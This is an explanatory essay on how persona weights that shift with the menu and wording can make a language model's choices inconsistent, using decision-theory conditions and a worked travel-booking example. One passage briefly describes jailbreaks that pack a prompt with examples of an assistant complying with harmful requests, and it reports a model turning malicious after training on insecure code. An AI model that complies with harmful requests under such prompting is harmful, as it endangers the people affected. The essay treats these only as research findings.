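# How context-dependent persona weights can make a language model's choices depend on irrelevant options and wording

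## Personas, menus and what consistent choice requires

Companies build chatbots and software agents on large language models, which are computer programs that continue text. People now let these agents make real choices, such as which hotel to book or which supplier to use. Economists and decision theorists have long had a standard for such choices, though people often fail to meet it. Roughly, someone who prefers the train to the flight should still prefer it when a third, worse option is added or the question is reworded.

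Language models might fail to choose consistently for a reason specific to them. A model can write in the voice of many different characters, called personas, and the text it is continuing affects how likely each persona is to answer. That text includes the list of options, so changing the list might change the persona. The system could then be inconsistent even if every persona were perfectly consistent. Working out when this can happen requires knowing where the personas come from and what exactly "consistent" means, since the word has several exact meanings, two of which share a name.

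### Where the personas come from

Given the text so far, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), a language model computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary to come next. As Beckmann and Butlin (2026) explain in *Where is the Mind?*, text is produced by drawing a token from that distribution, adding it to the text and repeating. The text so far is the context. It includes the developer's instructions, the conversation and any options the user has listed, and nothing in this process marks any part of it as irrelevant. Because the draw is random, the same request can get different answers on different runs, so we can speak of the probability that an assistant books the train. The model's parameters stay the same from one request to the next, so any systematic difference between its answers to two requests has to come from the context.

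Developers first pre-train a language model, adjusting it until it predicts a very large body of text well. Most of that text comes from people, who differ in what they know and want, and good prediction depends on picking up those differences. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, illustrate this with a story fragment about Linda, who wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a senior job that he has also been pursuing for months. A pre-trained model continued the story with David facing a dilemma and then writing a lukewarm reference. To write that continuation, the model had to represent what both characters believed and wanted. Marks and colleagues compare the model to an author and call the characters it has learned to simulate "personas". These include real people and fictional machines.

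The idea has a compact mathematical form. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, write the probability of the next utterance u in context c as

p(u | c) = ∫ p(u | c, z) p(z | c) dz

where z stands for a speaker in a particular state, with certain emotions, beliefs and goals. One can read the formula as a recipe: pick a speaker according to how probable that speaker is given the context, then write what the speaker would say. It describes the distribution of outputs. It does not imply that there is a moment inside the computer when the model picks someone.

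Pre-trained models make poor assistants, so developers post-train them on dialogues between a user and a character called the Assistant, reinforcing the responses they like. In Marks and colleagues' persona selection model, pre-training teaches a language model a distribution over personas, including many rival hypotheses about the Assistant, who might be helpful, rude or manipulative. Each post-training example is then evidence about the Assistant. If the Assistant answers request x with response y, hypotheses that predicted y gain weight and those that predicted something else lose it. On this account, post-training still leaves a distribution over possible Assistants, and the Assistant's traits largely determine how the post-trained model behaves.

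A small cue about who is speaking can change a model's answers on unrelated subjects. In an experiment that Marks and colleagues cite, Betley and colleagues trained a model to use archaic names for birds. The model then answered questions that had nothing to do with birds as if it were living in the nineteenth century, for instance by saying that the United States has 38 states. Using the old names is evidence that the speaker is from that period, and such a speaker would count 38 states.

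It is less settled how much the context can still shift a model's persona after post-training. According to the persona selection model, information in the conversation keeps shifting the distribution over personas. Marks and colleagues use this to explain jailbreaks that fill a prompt with examples of the Assistant complying with harmful requests, which they treat as overwhelming evidence that this Assistant complies with everything. Kang and colleagues argue instead that post-training makes the personality part of z largely independent of the context, and that only things like goals still vary with it. They compared seven openly available models before and after post-training. The post-trained versions predicted their own output very well and human dialogue much less well, while the earlier versions predicted both about equally well. This is good evidence that post-training narrows the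 range of voices, but it does not settle how narrow the range of preferences is, and preferences are what matter for choice. If post-training had fixed preferences completely, a shift between personas could not explain any inconsistency in an assistant's choices.

Marks and colleagues also allow that some behaviour may belong to no persona. They call it an open question how much of an assistant's behaviour the Assistant's character explains, and they say that a model can simulate a character badly. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, one Claude model worked out that it does, answered "No", and then corrected itself. They attribute this to a strong bias towards answering "No" to simple yes-or-no questions about arithmetic. A similar bias could also affect which option an assistant picks from a list, whatever the Assistant's character.

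### A persona as a maximiser

The argument also requires each persona to have stable preferences. These are usually represented by a utility function, which gives every option a number, and the persona picks the option with the highest number. This is an idealisation, because real people and fictional characters are less consistent. How good it is depends on what the model is asked to do.

Different personas show different preferences. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) offered post-trained models two tasks at a time and recorded which one the model chose to carry out. They then gave each task a number, its utility, chosen to fit those choices as closely as possible. They repeated this with prompts that called up other characters. The utilities of an evil persona had a correlation of −0.146 with those of the default Assistant,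 so the Assistant's preferences barely predicted the evil persona's. An explicit instruction can therefore still replace one set of preferences with another after post-training. It is much harder to say whether an extra entry in a list of trains can do the same.

Within a single format, one utility function can fit a model's choices very well. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports such fits for seven models on four topics, including countries and policies. A ranking fitted to some of a model's pairwise choices predicted, on average, 94.4% of the choices held back from the fit. The lowest figure among the 28 combinations of model and topic was 88.9%. All of these choices were between two outcomes, so the results don't show how adding a third would affect a model's choices.

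The fit gets worse when the form of the question varies. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six models a description of a user's tastes and asked two kinds of question about flights, apartments and hotels. One asked for the most the user would pay for an item. The other presented two items with their prices and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the user indifferent. Answers to the first kind of question should imply the answer to the second. Suppose the user would pay up to 100 pounds for a train that costs 60 and up to 200 pounds for a flight that costs 180. The train leaves the user 40 pounds better off and the flight only 20, so the flight would have to get 20 pounds cheaper. Ford and colleagues found large mismatches between the two kinds of answer. They averaged over repeated runs, so random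 variation does not explain the mismatches, and no single utility function that counts every dollar equally reproduced the averages.

That result has at least two possible explanations. The simulated user may have no stable valuations, in which case the idealisation fails. Or each kind of question may elicit a somewhat different character, whose valuations are stable. We cannot tell from the averages alone which explanation is right.

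### Menus, frames and weights

Call the set of options offered in one choice the menu, A. Call the wording and presentation the frame, f. "The train costs 60 pounds" and "the train saves 120 pounds on the flight" are two frames for the same menu, provided the flight's price of 180 pounds is known either way. Number the personas k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and let u_k be the utility function of persona k. The persona weight w_k(A, f) is the probability, given that menu and frame, that persona k is the one producing the answer. The weights are never negative and they add up to 1. Leaving ties aside, the probability that the system chooses option x is

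P(x | A, f) = Σ_k w_k(A, f) · c_k(x, A)

where c_k(x, A) is 1 if x has the highest u_k of anything on the menu, and 0 otherwise. In words, add up the weights of all the personas whose favourite is x.

This is the formula of Kang and colleagues applied to choices, with one added restriction. In their version, the context affects both which speaker is likely and what a given speaker says. Here the frame affects only the weights, so a persona who prefers the train prefers it under any wording. The menu affects both the weights and what each persona picks, since a persona can only pick from the available options, but each persona's utilities stay fixed. If the weights are fixed too, so that w_k(A, f) is the same number w_k for every menu and frame, the system is a fixed-weight mixture.

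The example throughout is a travel booking. An assistant has to get someone to another city and can choose a train T, a flight O or a second train D that is worse than T. It has two personas, one thrifty and one with the habits of an executive. To give them definite utilities, suppose each persona adds to the fare a charge for every hour of travel and prefers the option with the lowest total. The hourly charge is 20 pounds for the thrifty persona and 100 for the executive.

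| Option | Fare | Time | Total for the thrifty persona | Total for the executive persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T, train | £60 | 5 hours | £160 | £560 |
| O, flight | £180 | 2 hours | £220 | £380 |
| D, worse train | £75 | 6 hours | £195 | £675 |

The thrifty persona prefers the train (T) to the flight (O), and the executive persona prefers the flight. The flight costs 120 pounds more and saves three hours, so anyone who values an hour at less than 40 pounds takes the train and anyone who values it at more takes the flight. D costs more than T and takes longer, so both personas rank it below T, as would anyone who prefers cheaper, faster trips. The flight is not better than D on both counts, because D is much cheaper. Neither persona ever picks D when T is on the menu, which makes D irrelevant whenever T is available.

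### Four conditions on choice

Contraction consistency applies to definite choices. C(A) denotes the options a chooser is willing to take from menu A. *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024) states the condition as follows: if p is in C(A), and B is a smaller menu that still contains p, then p is in C(B). So an assistant that books T from {T, O, D} must also book T from {T, O}. Switching to O or booking nothing would violate the condition. Each of the two personas satisfies it, because the best option on a list is still the best after others are removed. The condition is also called the Chernoff axiom, property α, or independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA).

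Unfortunately a different condition is also called IIA. The psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed it in the 1950s for choices that involve chance, and the name used here is the constant-ratio rule. The odds between two options must not depend on what else is on offer:

P(x | A) / P(y | A) = P(x | B) / P(y | B)

for any two menus A and B that both contain x and y, as long as none of these probabilities is zero. If an assistant books T 60% of the time and O 40% of the time from {T, O}, and then books D 10% of the time once D is available, it must book T 54% of the time and O 36%, which keeps the odds at three to two. When every option has some chance, the rule amounts to giving each option a fixed positive score and choosing it with probability equal to its share of the scores on the menu.

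A system can break the constant-ratio rule without changing its most frequent choice. Suppose the three figures in that example were 52% for T, 38% for O and 10% for D. The odds between T and O have changed, so the rule fails. But T is the most frequent choice from both menus, so someone who recorded only the most frequent choice would find no violation of contraction consistency. A reported "violation of IIA" could therefore be either a modest drift in the odds or a switch in the most frequent choice. *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* (2020) formally links the constant-ratio rule to contraction consistency by showing that Luce's axiom is equivalent to choosing in two steps. The first step deterministically narrows the menu in line with the weak axiom of revealed preference, which implies contraction consistency for anyone who always chooses something. The second step chooses randomly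 among the remaining options, with probabilities that stay consistent from one menu to another.

Regularity is weaker than the constant-ratio rule. It requires that adding an option to a menu never raise the probability of choosing an existing option. If the assistant books T half the time from {T, O}, it may not book T 60% of the time from {T, O, D}. The constant-ratio rule guarantees regularity because it requires any probability given to a new option to come proportionally from the existing ones. But choices can satisfy regularity and still break the constant-ratio rule. If the probabilities go from 50% each for T and O to 40% for T, 50% for O and 10% for D, neither T nor O has become more likely, but the odds between them have changed. The clearest violation of regularity is the decoy effect, in which adding an inferior option, D, raises the probability of choosing the option that is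 better than it, T.

Under the independence axiom of expected utility theory, someone who prefers gamble p to gamble q should also prefer "p with probability α, otherwise r" to "q with probability α, otherwise r", for any gamble r and any probability α greater than 0 and at most 1. If the travel assistant prefers T to O, for example, it should also prefer a coin toss between T and staying at home to a coin toss between O and staying at home. This axiom is different from independence of irrelevant alternatives, which concerns adding an option to a menu. Here the assistant chooses between two options both times, and staying at home is a possible outcome of each gamble in the second choice.

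## What a fixed mix of personas can and cannot produce

Suppose the persona weights are fixed at w for the thrifty persona and 1 − w for the executive persona. The assistant's bookings still depend on how it combines the two. It could pick one persona at random, with the weights as probabilities, and book the option that persona prefers. Or it could use the weights to average the two personas' utilities and book the option with the highest average.

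### Drawing a persona or averaging utilities

With equal weights, an assistant that draws a persona books the train T half the time and the flight O half the time. One that averages the personas' totals always books the flight, because its average total is 300 pounds and the train's is 360. Averaging values each hour of travel at 100 − 80w pounds, where w is the thrifty persona's weight. The train has the lower average total only when an hour is valued at less than 40 pounds, which requires w to be more than three quarters.

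An averaging assistant therefore behaves like a single persona with in-between tastes. The formula

U(x) = Σ_k w_k u_k(x)

gives each option one number, and with fixed weights that number does not depend on what else is on the menu. Picking the highest number satisfies contraction consistency, just as it does for any one persona. (If each persona maximises expected utility, so does the average.)

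The averaging assistant's in-between tastes can favour an option that neither persona would pick. An example is an express train that costs 115 pounds and takes three hours. Its total is 175 pounds for the thrifty persona, who prefers T at 160, and 415 for the executive, who prefers the flight at 380. Its average is 295, lower than the flight's 300, so the averaging assistant always books the express, while the drawing assistant never does. Averaging also needs the personas' utilities to be on a common scale, whereas drawing uses only the rankings. If the executive's totals counted for a tenth as much, the executive's ranking would be the same, but the average would favour T over the flight.

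Drawing is the closer match to Kang and colleagues' formula, in which each speaker contributes a share of the probability. *Mixture-of-Personas Language Models for Population Simulation* describes a system that explicitly draws a persona and an example of its behaviour at random, according to learned weights, to make a language model's answers as varied as a real population's. *Agentic Economic Modeling* (2025) proposes generating decisions from many personas and then reweighting them until the mixture matches real customers' choices. Neither system shows what an ordinary assistant does internally, and a model might well simulate one blended character. But with fixed weights, a blended character cannot produce the inconsistencies at issue, so the rest of this section is about drawing.

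### An added option cannot help an existing one

A random utility model draws a ranking from a fixed distribution and then picks the top available option. Economists mostly use these models for populations, where the weights are the shares of people with each ranking. A mixture of personas with fixed weights has the same mathematics.

Every random utility model satisfies regularity. The personas who choose x from a menu are those who rank x above everything else on it. When another option is added, only those who also rank x above the new option still choose x, so the group cannot grow.

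Since the weights are fixed, adding an option cannot raise the probability of choosing x. This would not follow if adding the option also changed the weights.

In the travel example, neither persona picks the worse train D when T is available, so adding D should leave the probabilities of T and O unchanged. This prediction is stronger than regularity, which only rules out increases. A fixed-weight mixture of maximisers cannot produce a decoy effect, or a compromise effect in which the middle option's own probability rises.

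Regularity is one of a larger family of conditions. With three options x, y and z, consider

P(x | {x, y}) − P(x | {x, y, z})

This is the total weight of the personas who rank z first, x second and y third, because they are the ones who take x until z appears. Similarly,

1 − P(x | {x, y}) − P(x | {x, z}) + P(x | {x, y, z})

is the total weight of the personas who rank x last. Neither can be negative, since weights can't be. Block and Marschak (1959), in *Random Orderings and Stochastic Theories of Response*, established that the choice probabilities of any random utility model must meet conditions of this kind. In 1978 Falmagne proved the converse, as *Frame-dependent Random Utility* (2025) recounts: if none of these expressions is negative, some fixed distribution over rankings reproduces the data exactly. With three options, regularity on every menu is enough to guarantee this. With four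 or more it isn't, and the longer expressions have to be checked as well.

### The second bus

A fixed-weight mixture can still break the constant-ratio rule. Suppose a traveller's assistant has two equally weighted personas, a car-lover and a bus-lover who doesn't care about the bus's colour. Offered a car and a red bus, the assistant picks each half the time. If the options also include a blue bus that is otherwise identical, the car-lover still takes the car and the bus-lover takes each bus half the time, so the ratio of car to red-bus choices rises from 1:1 to 2:1.

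| Menu | Car | Red bus | Blue bus | Odds of car to red bus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, red bus | 1/2 | 1/2 | – | 1:1 |
| Car, red bus, blue bus | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 2:1 |

Replacing the bus-lover with two personas of weight 1/4, one who prefers red buses and one who prefers blue, avoids ties. The constant-ratio rule would require one third for each option, so adding a blue bus would cut the car's share from one half to one third. The example adapts an objection to Luce's rule that the economist Gérard Debreu published in 1960. Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014) note in *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization* that the psychologist Amos Tversky later gave the name "similarity effect" to the pattern in which the new bus takes its choices from the option it resembles.

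*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), which interprets models' token probabilities as a random utility model, treats independence of irrelevant alternatives as a consequence of random utility. This is correct for the logit model, in which each option's utility gets its own independent random error of a particular shape and the choices follow Luce's rule, but not in general, because the two-bus mixture is also a random utility model. A language model that fails a constant-ratio test could therefore still be a fixed-weight mixture of perfectly consistent personas. Such a mixture could also seem to show a decoy effect if the test used only the odds between T and O, because adding a second flight much like O would shift those odds towards T without making T any more likely. A test for a decoy effect therefore has to use T's share of all the choices.

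Adding options can change even the most frequent choice of a fixed mix of personas. In a version of the example that Gul and colleagues use, a traveller offered a train and any one bus takes the bus 60% of the time. Offered the train and three buses of different colours, the traveller takes the train 40% of the time and each bus 20%. A mixture produces these percentages if 60% of its weight is on personas that prefer any bus to the train, divided evenly by favourite colour. An assistant that always gave its most probable answer would then choose the bus when offered one bus and the train, but the train when offered all four options. This violates contraction consistency, even though every persona satisfies it and the weights are the same in both cases.

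A fixed mix of personas can also produce cyclic preferences between pairs. For example, three equally weighted personas might rank three cities in the orders Oslo, Paris, Rome; Paris, Rome, Oslo; and Rome, Oslo, Paris. Two thirds of the weight then favours Oslo over Paris, two thirds Paris over Rome, and two thirds Rome over Oslo. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) uses this result, known in voting theory as the Condorcet paradox, to show how consistent individuals can look inconsistent when pooled. But a fixed mix limits how large the majorities in such a cycle can be. Any one ranking agrees with at least one and at most two of the claims "Oslo over Paris", "Paris over Rome" and "Rome over Oslo", so the three probabilities must add up to between 1 and 2. No fixed mix of rankings can therefore produce three majorities of 70%, which would add up to 2.1.

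Si applies the idea to an experiment in which people chose between snacks. They picked KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over fruit snacks 58% of the time, and KitKat over fruit snacks only 61% of the time. If everyone had the same tastes and the choice depended only on how far apart two snacks were in value, the last figure should have been at least 84%. A population in which everyone has a definite ranking and 39% put fruit snacks first fits all three figures, so these choices could arise even if no one found chocolate and fruit hard to compare.

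### When the personas are noisy

So far each persona has always picked its favourite. A simulated character may be less reliable than that, so let persona k choose x from menu A with some probability p_k(x | A). The mixture becomes

P(x | A) = Σ_k w_k · p_k(x | A)

If every persona is regular, adding an option cannot raise any p_k(x | A), so with fixed weights it cannot raise their weighted sum. If an added option does raise the probability of an existing one, either the weights changed or at least one persona is irregular.

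In an example in Si's appendix, two people choose with some randomness, and the pooled figures give them equal weight. The example might seem to show that pooling alone can produce this effect.

| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses x from {x, y} | 20% | 70% | 45% |
| Chooses x from {x, y, z} | 30% | 80% | 55% |
| Chooses y from {x, y, z} | 60% | 5% | 32.5% |

Person 1 chooses y most often from both menus, and Person 2 chooses x most often from both. When their choices are pooled, y is chosen over x by 55% to 45%, but x gets a majority once z is added. Pooling people with different tastes causes this reversal of the majority, as Si says, but it does not cause the violation of regularity, since adding z raises x's probability by ten percentage points for each person separately. Both people satisfy a condition called simple scalability, under which every option has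 a place on one scale and a higher place means a better chance of being chosen. That condition does not guarantee regularity, because it lets the relation between place and probability differ between menus of two and menus of three. If both people's choices had satisfied regularity, adding z could not have raised x's pooled share from under half to over half. Regularity does allow an option to come out ahead with less than half, as the train did with 40% in the example of the three buses.

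A persona who follows Luce's rule is always regular. But Caliari and Petri (2025), in *The Luce Model, Regularity, and Choice Overload*, study people who first shortlist some options and then apply Luce's rule to the shortlist, and these people can be irregular. Suppose a persona gives T a score of 3, O a score of 6 and D a score of 1. Offered T and O, it shortlists both and picks T a third of the time. Offered all three, it shortlists only the two trains, T and D, perhaps because they are easy to compare, and picks T three quarters of the time. Adding D more than doubles T's chances, even though the persona stays the same.

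A language model trained on human text could easily have learned characters like this, since people make shortlists too. We can't tell from the size of a decoy effect whether it comes from such a character or from a shift in the weights.

### Regular choices from inconsistent personas

Conversely, if a model's choices satisfy every condition for a random utility model, this does not establish that each persona has a stable ranking. *Irrational Random Utility Models* (Caliari and Petri, 2024) shows that such choices can sometimes come from a mix in which no persona has one.

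Their example is a restaurant where half the diners rank chicken first, then steak, then frogs' legs, and the other half rank steak first, then chicken, then frogs' legs. In a second group, every diner breaks contraction consistency. Half of them order chicken when the menu is chicken and steak but switch to steak if frogs' legs are also available, and the other half do the reverse. Nobody in this group orders frogs' legs if there is anything else. The inconsistencies cancel out, so the restaurant sells exactly the same share of each dish from every menu to either group.

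In this example the cancellation depends on an even split. If 51% of the original diners put chicken first and 49% put steak first, at least 2% of any population that produces the same sales must be consistent. With more varied preferences, the split doesn't have to be even. Caliari and Petri prove that if no single ranking has more than a quarter of the weight, a population in which nobody maximises anything could have produced the same data.

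The two-bus example qualifies once each persona has a strict ranking. Suppose there are four personas, each with weight 1/4. Two rank the car first and two rank it last. In each pair, one persona prefers the red bus to the blue bus and the other prefers the blue to the red. The table compares these personas with four that have no ranking, listing the choices of personas 1 to 4 in order.

| Menu | Four personas with rankings | Four personas without rankings |
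|---|---|---|
| Car, red, blue | car, car, red, blue | car, car, red, blue |
| Car, red | car, car, red, red | red, car, car, red |
| Car, blue | car, car, blue, blue | car, blue, blue, car |
| Red, blue | red, blue, red, blue | red, blue, red, blue |

The totals in each row are the same for both groups, but every persona in the right-hand column violates contraction consistency. The first, for example, takes the car when all three options are available but switches to the red bus when the blue bus is removed.

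Regular data are more informative when one persona dominates. If choices among three options are regular and one ranking has more than two thirds of the weight, Caliari and Petri's results imply that at least some choosers must be consistent. This could apply to an assistant if post-training has left one character with most of the weight, though the threshold rises towards 100% as the number of menus grows.

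With people, a researcher can settle this by watching the same diner choose from different menus. But each separate request to a language model is a new draw, so the researcher can't follow one persona across requests unless the prompt fixes it.

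## How an added option can change which persona chooses

If the persona weights are fixed, adding the worse train D to a list of T and O cannot make the assistant more likely to book T. But a language model computes its answer from all the text so far, including the list. People looking for cheap trains tend to write different lists from people who fly for work. If a model has learned that difference, a second train on the list is evidence about the traveller, even if no persona would book that train.

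### The menu as evidence

Let π_k be the weight of persona k before the menu appears, given everything else in the context. Let q_k(A) be the probability that a text in which k makes the choice would contain menu A. By Bayes' rule, the weight once the menu has appeared is

w_k(A) = π_k q_k(A) / Σ_j π_j q_j(A)

Each persona's new weight is proportional to its old weight times the probability of the menu given that persona, and the denominator only makes the weights add up to 1. The new weights depend on how often each persona makes the choice in texts that contain such a list, regardless of who typed the list. In a booking conversation, for example, the user usually types it and the assistant chooses.

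Suppose the thrifty and executive personas start out equally likely, and the two menus appear in their texts at the following invented rates.

| Persona | Prior weight | {T, O} per 10,000 texts | {T, O, D} per 10,000 texts | Weight given {T, O} | Weight given {T, O, D} |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thrifty | 0.5 | 20 | 7 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Executive | 0.5 | 30 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The list with D is 35% as common as the list without it in the thrifty persona's texts, but only 10% as common in the executive's. Adding D therefore multiplies the odds of thrifty to executive by 35/10, or 3.5, raising them from 2:3 to 7:3.

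The thrifty persona still books T and the executive persona still books O. The assistant draws one of them at random, and it now books T 70% of the time instead of 40% and never books D. This is a decoy effect and violates regularity, even though each persona chooses consistently.

Bayes' rule also shows when this can't happen. If the menu is equally likely under every persona, q_k(A) cancels and the weights stay at π_k. It is even enough for the longer menu to be less likely than the shorter one by the same factor under every persona. The weights are then the same for both menus, so the system behaves like a fixed-weight mixture on them and regularity holds. For example, if the text says that a booking site fills its lists at random, the presence of D gives no information about the traveller.

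Something similar happens in training. Marks and colleagues recount that a model trained to write insecure code can become malicious in general, but not if the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code. They explain that writing insecure code on request is not evidence of a malicious character.

On this account, D raises T's share because of the texts in which options like D usually appear. D is worse than T, but that only ensures that nobody picks D instead. If the list labelled the slow train's fare a corporate rate without changing the amount, T would still beat that train on price and time. But if corporate rates are more common in the executive's texts, adding the labelled option would shift weight towards the executive persona, and T's share would fall below 40%. An explanation based only on how the added train compares with T in fare and time would predict the same effect with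 or without the label.

### When the definite choice flips

Some systems always give their most probable answer. Such an assistant breaks contraction consistency because it books O from {T, O}, where O has 60% of the probability, but T from {T, O, D}, where T has 70%.

An assistant that averages the personas' utilities can do the same. With fixed weights, averaging gives each option one number, and nothing can go wrong. With weights that depend on the menu, the average is

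U_A(x) = Σ_k w_k(A) u_k(x)

so the assistant maximises one utility function for the short list and another for the long one. Whether this changes the booking depends on how strongly each persona's preferences count. If we average the totals in pounds, the assistant values an hour of travel at 68 pounds without D and 44 pounds with it. Both are above the 40 pounds at which the train becomes the better choice, so the assistant books the flight from both lists. Listing D would have to multiply the odds by more than 4.5, not 3.5, to change the booking.

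However, the totals in pounds give the executive persona more influence, because it prefers the flight by 180 pounds while the thrifty persona prefers the train by only 60. Dividing all the executive's totals by three makes the two preferences equally strong without changing the executive's ranking. The assistant books the option with the lowest average, and the averages are now as follows.

| Menu | Weights (thrifty, executive) | T | O | D | Booking |
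|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {T, O} | 0.4, 0.6 | 176 | 164 | – | O |
| {T, O, D} | 0.7, 0.3 | 168 | 192 | 204 | T |

On this scale, the definite choice flips from O to T and contraction consistency fails. An averaging assistant also responds to evidence less smoothly than one that draws a persona. Most small changes in its weights don't affect the booking, but an occasional one reverses it.

### A limit on how far an option can rise

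The size of a decoy effect puts a lower limit on how far the weights must have moved, provided each persona is regular. The bound comes from no published source, so here is the whole derivation. Let menu B be menu A with one or more options added, let x be an option on both, and let p_k(x | A) be the probability that persona k chooses x from A. Then

P(x | B) − P(x | A) = Σ_k w_k(B) p_k(x | B) − Σ_k w_k(A) p_k(x | A)

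If persona k is regular, p_k(x | B) is no larger than p_k(x | A). Putting the larger number in its place gives

P(x | B) − P(x | A) ≤ Σ_k [w_k(B) − w_k(A)] p_k(x | A)

The right-hand side is largest when every persona that gains weight always chooses x and every persona that loses weight never does. In that case it equals the sum of the gains. Because the weights add up to 1 before and after, the gains equal the losses, and each is half the total change:

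P(x | B) − P(x | A) ≤ ½ Σ_k |w_k(B) − w_k(A)|

Statisticians call the right-hand side the total variation distance between the old and the new weights. In the travel example, the thrifty persona's weight rises by 0.3 and the executive's falls by 0.3, so the distance is 0.3. T's probability also rises by 0.3, which is the limit, because the persona that gains weight always books T and the one that loses weight never does.

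The bound limits only increases in x's probability, since a good new option can lower it by any amount without changing the weights. The bound fails if some persona is irregular. For example, the previous section's persona who shortlists the two trains raises T's probability even when the weights don't change.

We can also ask how strong the evidence in the menu has to be. Call R the largest factor by which listing the new option changes the odds between any two personas. Lump together all the personas that gain weight, and let p be their combined weight at the start. Their new weight is at most Rp / (1 − p + Rp), and the gain is greatest when p = 1 / (1 + √R). The distance therefore cannot exceed

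(√R − 1) / (√R + 1)

For R = 3.5 this is just over 0.30, so the shift in the example is close to the largest that evidence of that strength could produce. A rise of ten percentage points needs R to be at least about 1.5, and a rise of five points needs about 1.2. Fairly weak evidence can produce a noticeable decoy effect if the initial weights are well spread across personas, but the same evidence has a much smaller effect if one persona has nearly all the weight.

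### Two rankings with shifting probabilities

The economists Manzini and Mariotti (2016) developed a theory of the two-persona case for people and households in *Dual Random Utility Maximisation*. They start with a chooser who uses one of two rankings at random, then let the probability of using the first ranking, α(A), depend on the menu A, as long as it stays strictly between 0 and 1. The thrifty and executive personas fit this model, with α rising from 0.4 to 0.7 when D is added to the list.

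Manzini and Mariotti give several reasons why α might depend on the menu. A tempting item could make a person's impulsive side more likely to take over. In a household, husband and wife may each usually decide about certain goods, so what is on offer affects who decides. The household case is very close to the persona account. In their version of an older example from Luce and Raiffa, a diner who would otherwise order chicken switches to steak on seeing frogs' legs on the menu, because the frogs' legs are a sign of what the other dishes will be like. The extra item there is evidence about the options, whereas in the travel example D is evidence about the chooser.

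This model produces a decoy effect when both rankings place the target t above the decoy d, the rankings disagree about t and its rival o, and adding d raises the probability of the ranking that favours t. Manzini and Mariotti point out that the same mechanism also works when the decoy is worse than both t and o, or better than t but unavailable. A sold-out train on a list would be an example of the second kind, since nobody can book it but it is still part of the text from which a language model computes its answer.

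A compromise effect requires an added option that makes T the middle one. A coach that costs 20 pounds and takes nine hours would do this, because it is cheaper and slower than T, which is cheaper and slower than the flight. The thrifty and executive personas both prefer T to the coach, so if listing the coach multiplies the odds of thrifty to executive by 3.5, T again rises from 40% to 70%.

The effect can persist even if one persona prefers the coach. A backpacker persona who values an hour at only 5 pounds would take T when there is no coach and the coach when there is one. If the weights start at 0.6 for the executive, 0.3 for the thrifty persona and 0.1 for the backpacker, the model chooses T 40% of the time. Suppose listing the coach is 3.5 times as likely in the thrifty persona's and the backpacker's texts as in the executive's. Adding the coach then changes the weights to 0.3, 0.525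 and 0.175, so the model chooses T 52.5% of the time, the flight 30% and the coach 17.5%. T's share rises by 12.5 percentage points even though the backpacker switches to the coach. With fixed weights, it would have fallen to 30%.

The similarity effect violates regularity only in a stronger version, where adding the blue bus to the previous section's two-bus example raises the car's share above one half. In the example itself, the blue bus took its choices from the red bus and left the car at one half, which fixed weights allow. Manzini and Mariotti (2018), in *Dual random utility maximisation*, the journal version of their paper, count the similarity effect among the effects that violate regularity, but this is true only of the stronger version. Shifting weights can produce that version only if a list with two buses is evidence for the car-lover. Such a list seems more likely to be evidence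 against the car-lover, since someone who lists two buses is probably considering taking a bus. Bayes' rule therefore gives more reason to expect decoy effects than the stronger similarity effect, although the two-ranking model permits both.

A model that lets α vary freely still rules out some patterns of choice, although Manzini and Mariotti call menu-dependence a catch-all concept. They prove that two rankings with menu-dependent probabilities can produce a set of choice probabilities if and only if three conditions hold. The conditions concern only whether a choice has probability zero, one or something in between.

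1. Removing options from a menu never makes a possible choice impossible or a certain choice uncertain, as long as the option itself is still there.
2. An added option has some chance only if its arrival makes an existing option impossible, or makes a certain one merely possible.
3. If adding an option does this to x on a large menu, it also does it to x on any smaller menu that contains x.

The first two conditions together imply that the chooser never has more than two possible choices from any menu. Suppose there were three. If we remove one, the other two remain possible by the first condition. Putting it back then makes no option impossible and no certain choice uncertain, so by the second condition it should have had no chance of being chosen. In the backpacker example, the assistant chooses T, the flight and the coach with positive probability. No two rankings can reproduce that pattern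 or the original two-bus figures. Manzini and Mariotti leave open what the corresponding conditions are for more than two rankings. A language model usually gives every listed option at least a tiny probability, so applying the conditions to one requires some tolerance. For people, Manzini and Mariotti expect real data to fit the theory only roughly, with most choices going to two options.

Shifting weights can also produce cycles that a fixed mix cannot. Suppose one persona ranks three cities Oslo, Rome, Paris and another ranks them Paris, Rome, Oslo. The first persona has a weight of 0.9 for Oslo versus Paris and 0.1 for each of the other two pairs. The assistant then picks Oslo over Paris, Paris over Rome, and Rome over Oslo, each 90% of the time. These three probabilities add up to 2.7, but in any fixed mix their sum can't exceed 2. The rankings come from an example by Manzini and Mariotti,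 who use majorities of two thirds.

They take α(A) as given. We can use Bayes' rule to explain its value, but only if we know how often each persona's texts contain each menu.

### Where such weights could come from

For a pre-trained model, those frequencies would come from its training text. Kang and colleagues, who describe pre-trained models as mixtures over implicit authors, note that the context usually gives little information about who is speaking, so many speakers remain plausible. If a prompt consists of one sentence and a list of trains, the list is a large part of the evidence about the speaker. Stating a few traits doesn't narrow the possibilities much, because very different people share them. Kang and colleagues warn that two runs from the same short description can produce people with incompatible further traits, which they don't consider a model error. They recommend providing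 a long life story as context to hold a model to roughly one person. On the Bayesian account, such a story should also shrink decoy effects, since one extra train would add little to the evidence already available about the traveller.

There is good evidence that pre-trained models learn a realistic spread of voices. Kang and colleagues compared utterances by models with utterances by people, using a score on which 1 means that the two sets are statistically indistinguishable. Pre-trained models scored between 0.95 and 0.97 on three collections of conversations. This shows that the mixture as a whole resembles human text, but not that the weights respond correctly to a list of options. Text is also an imperfect record of choice because, as Kang and colleagues observe, people often write about what they intend to do, which can be quite different from what they actually do.

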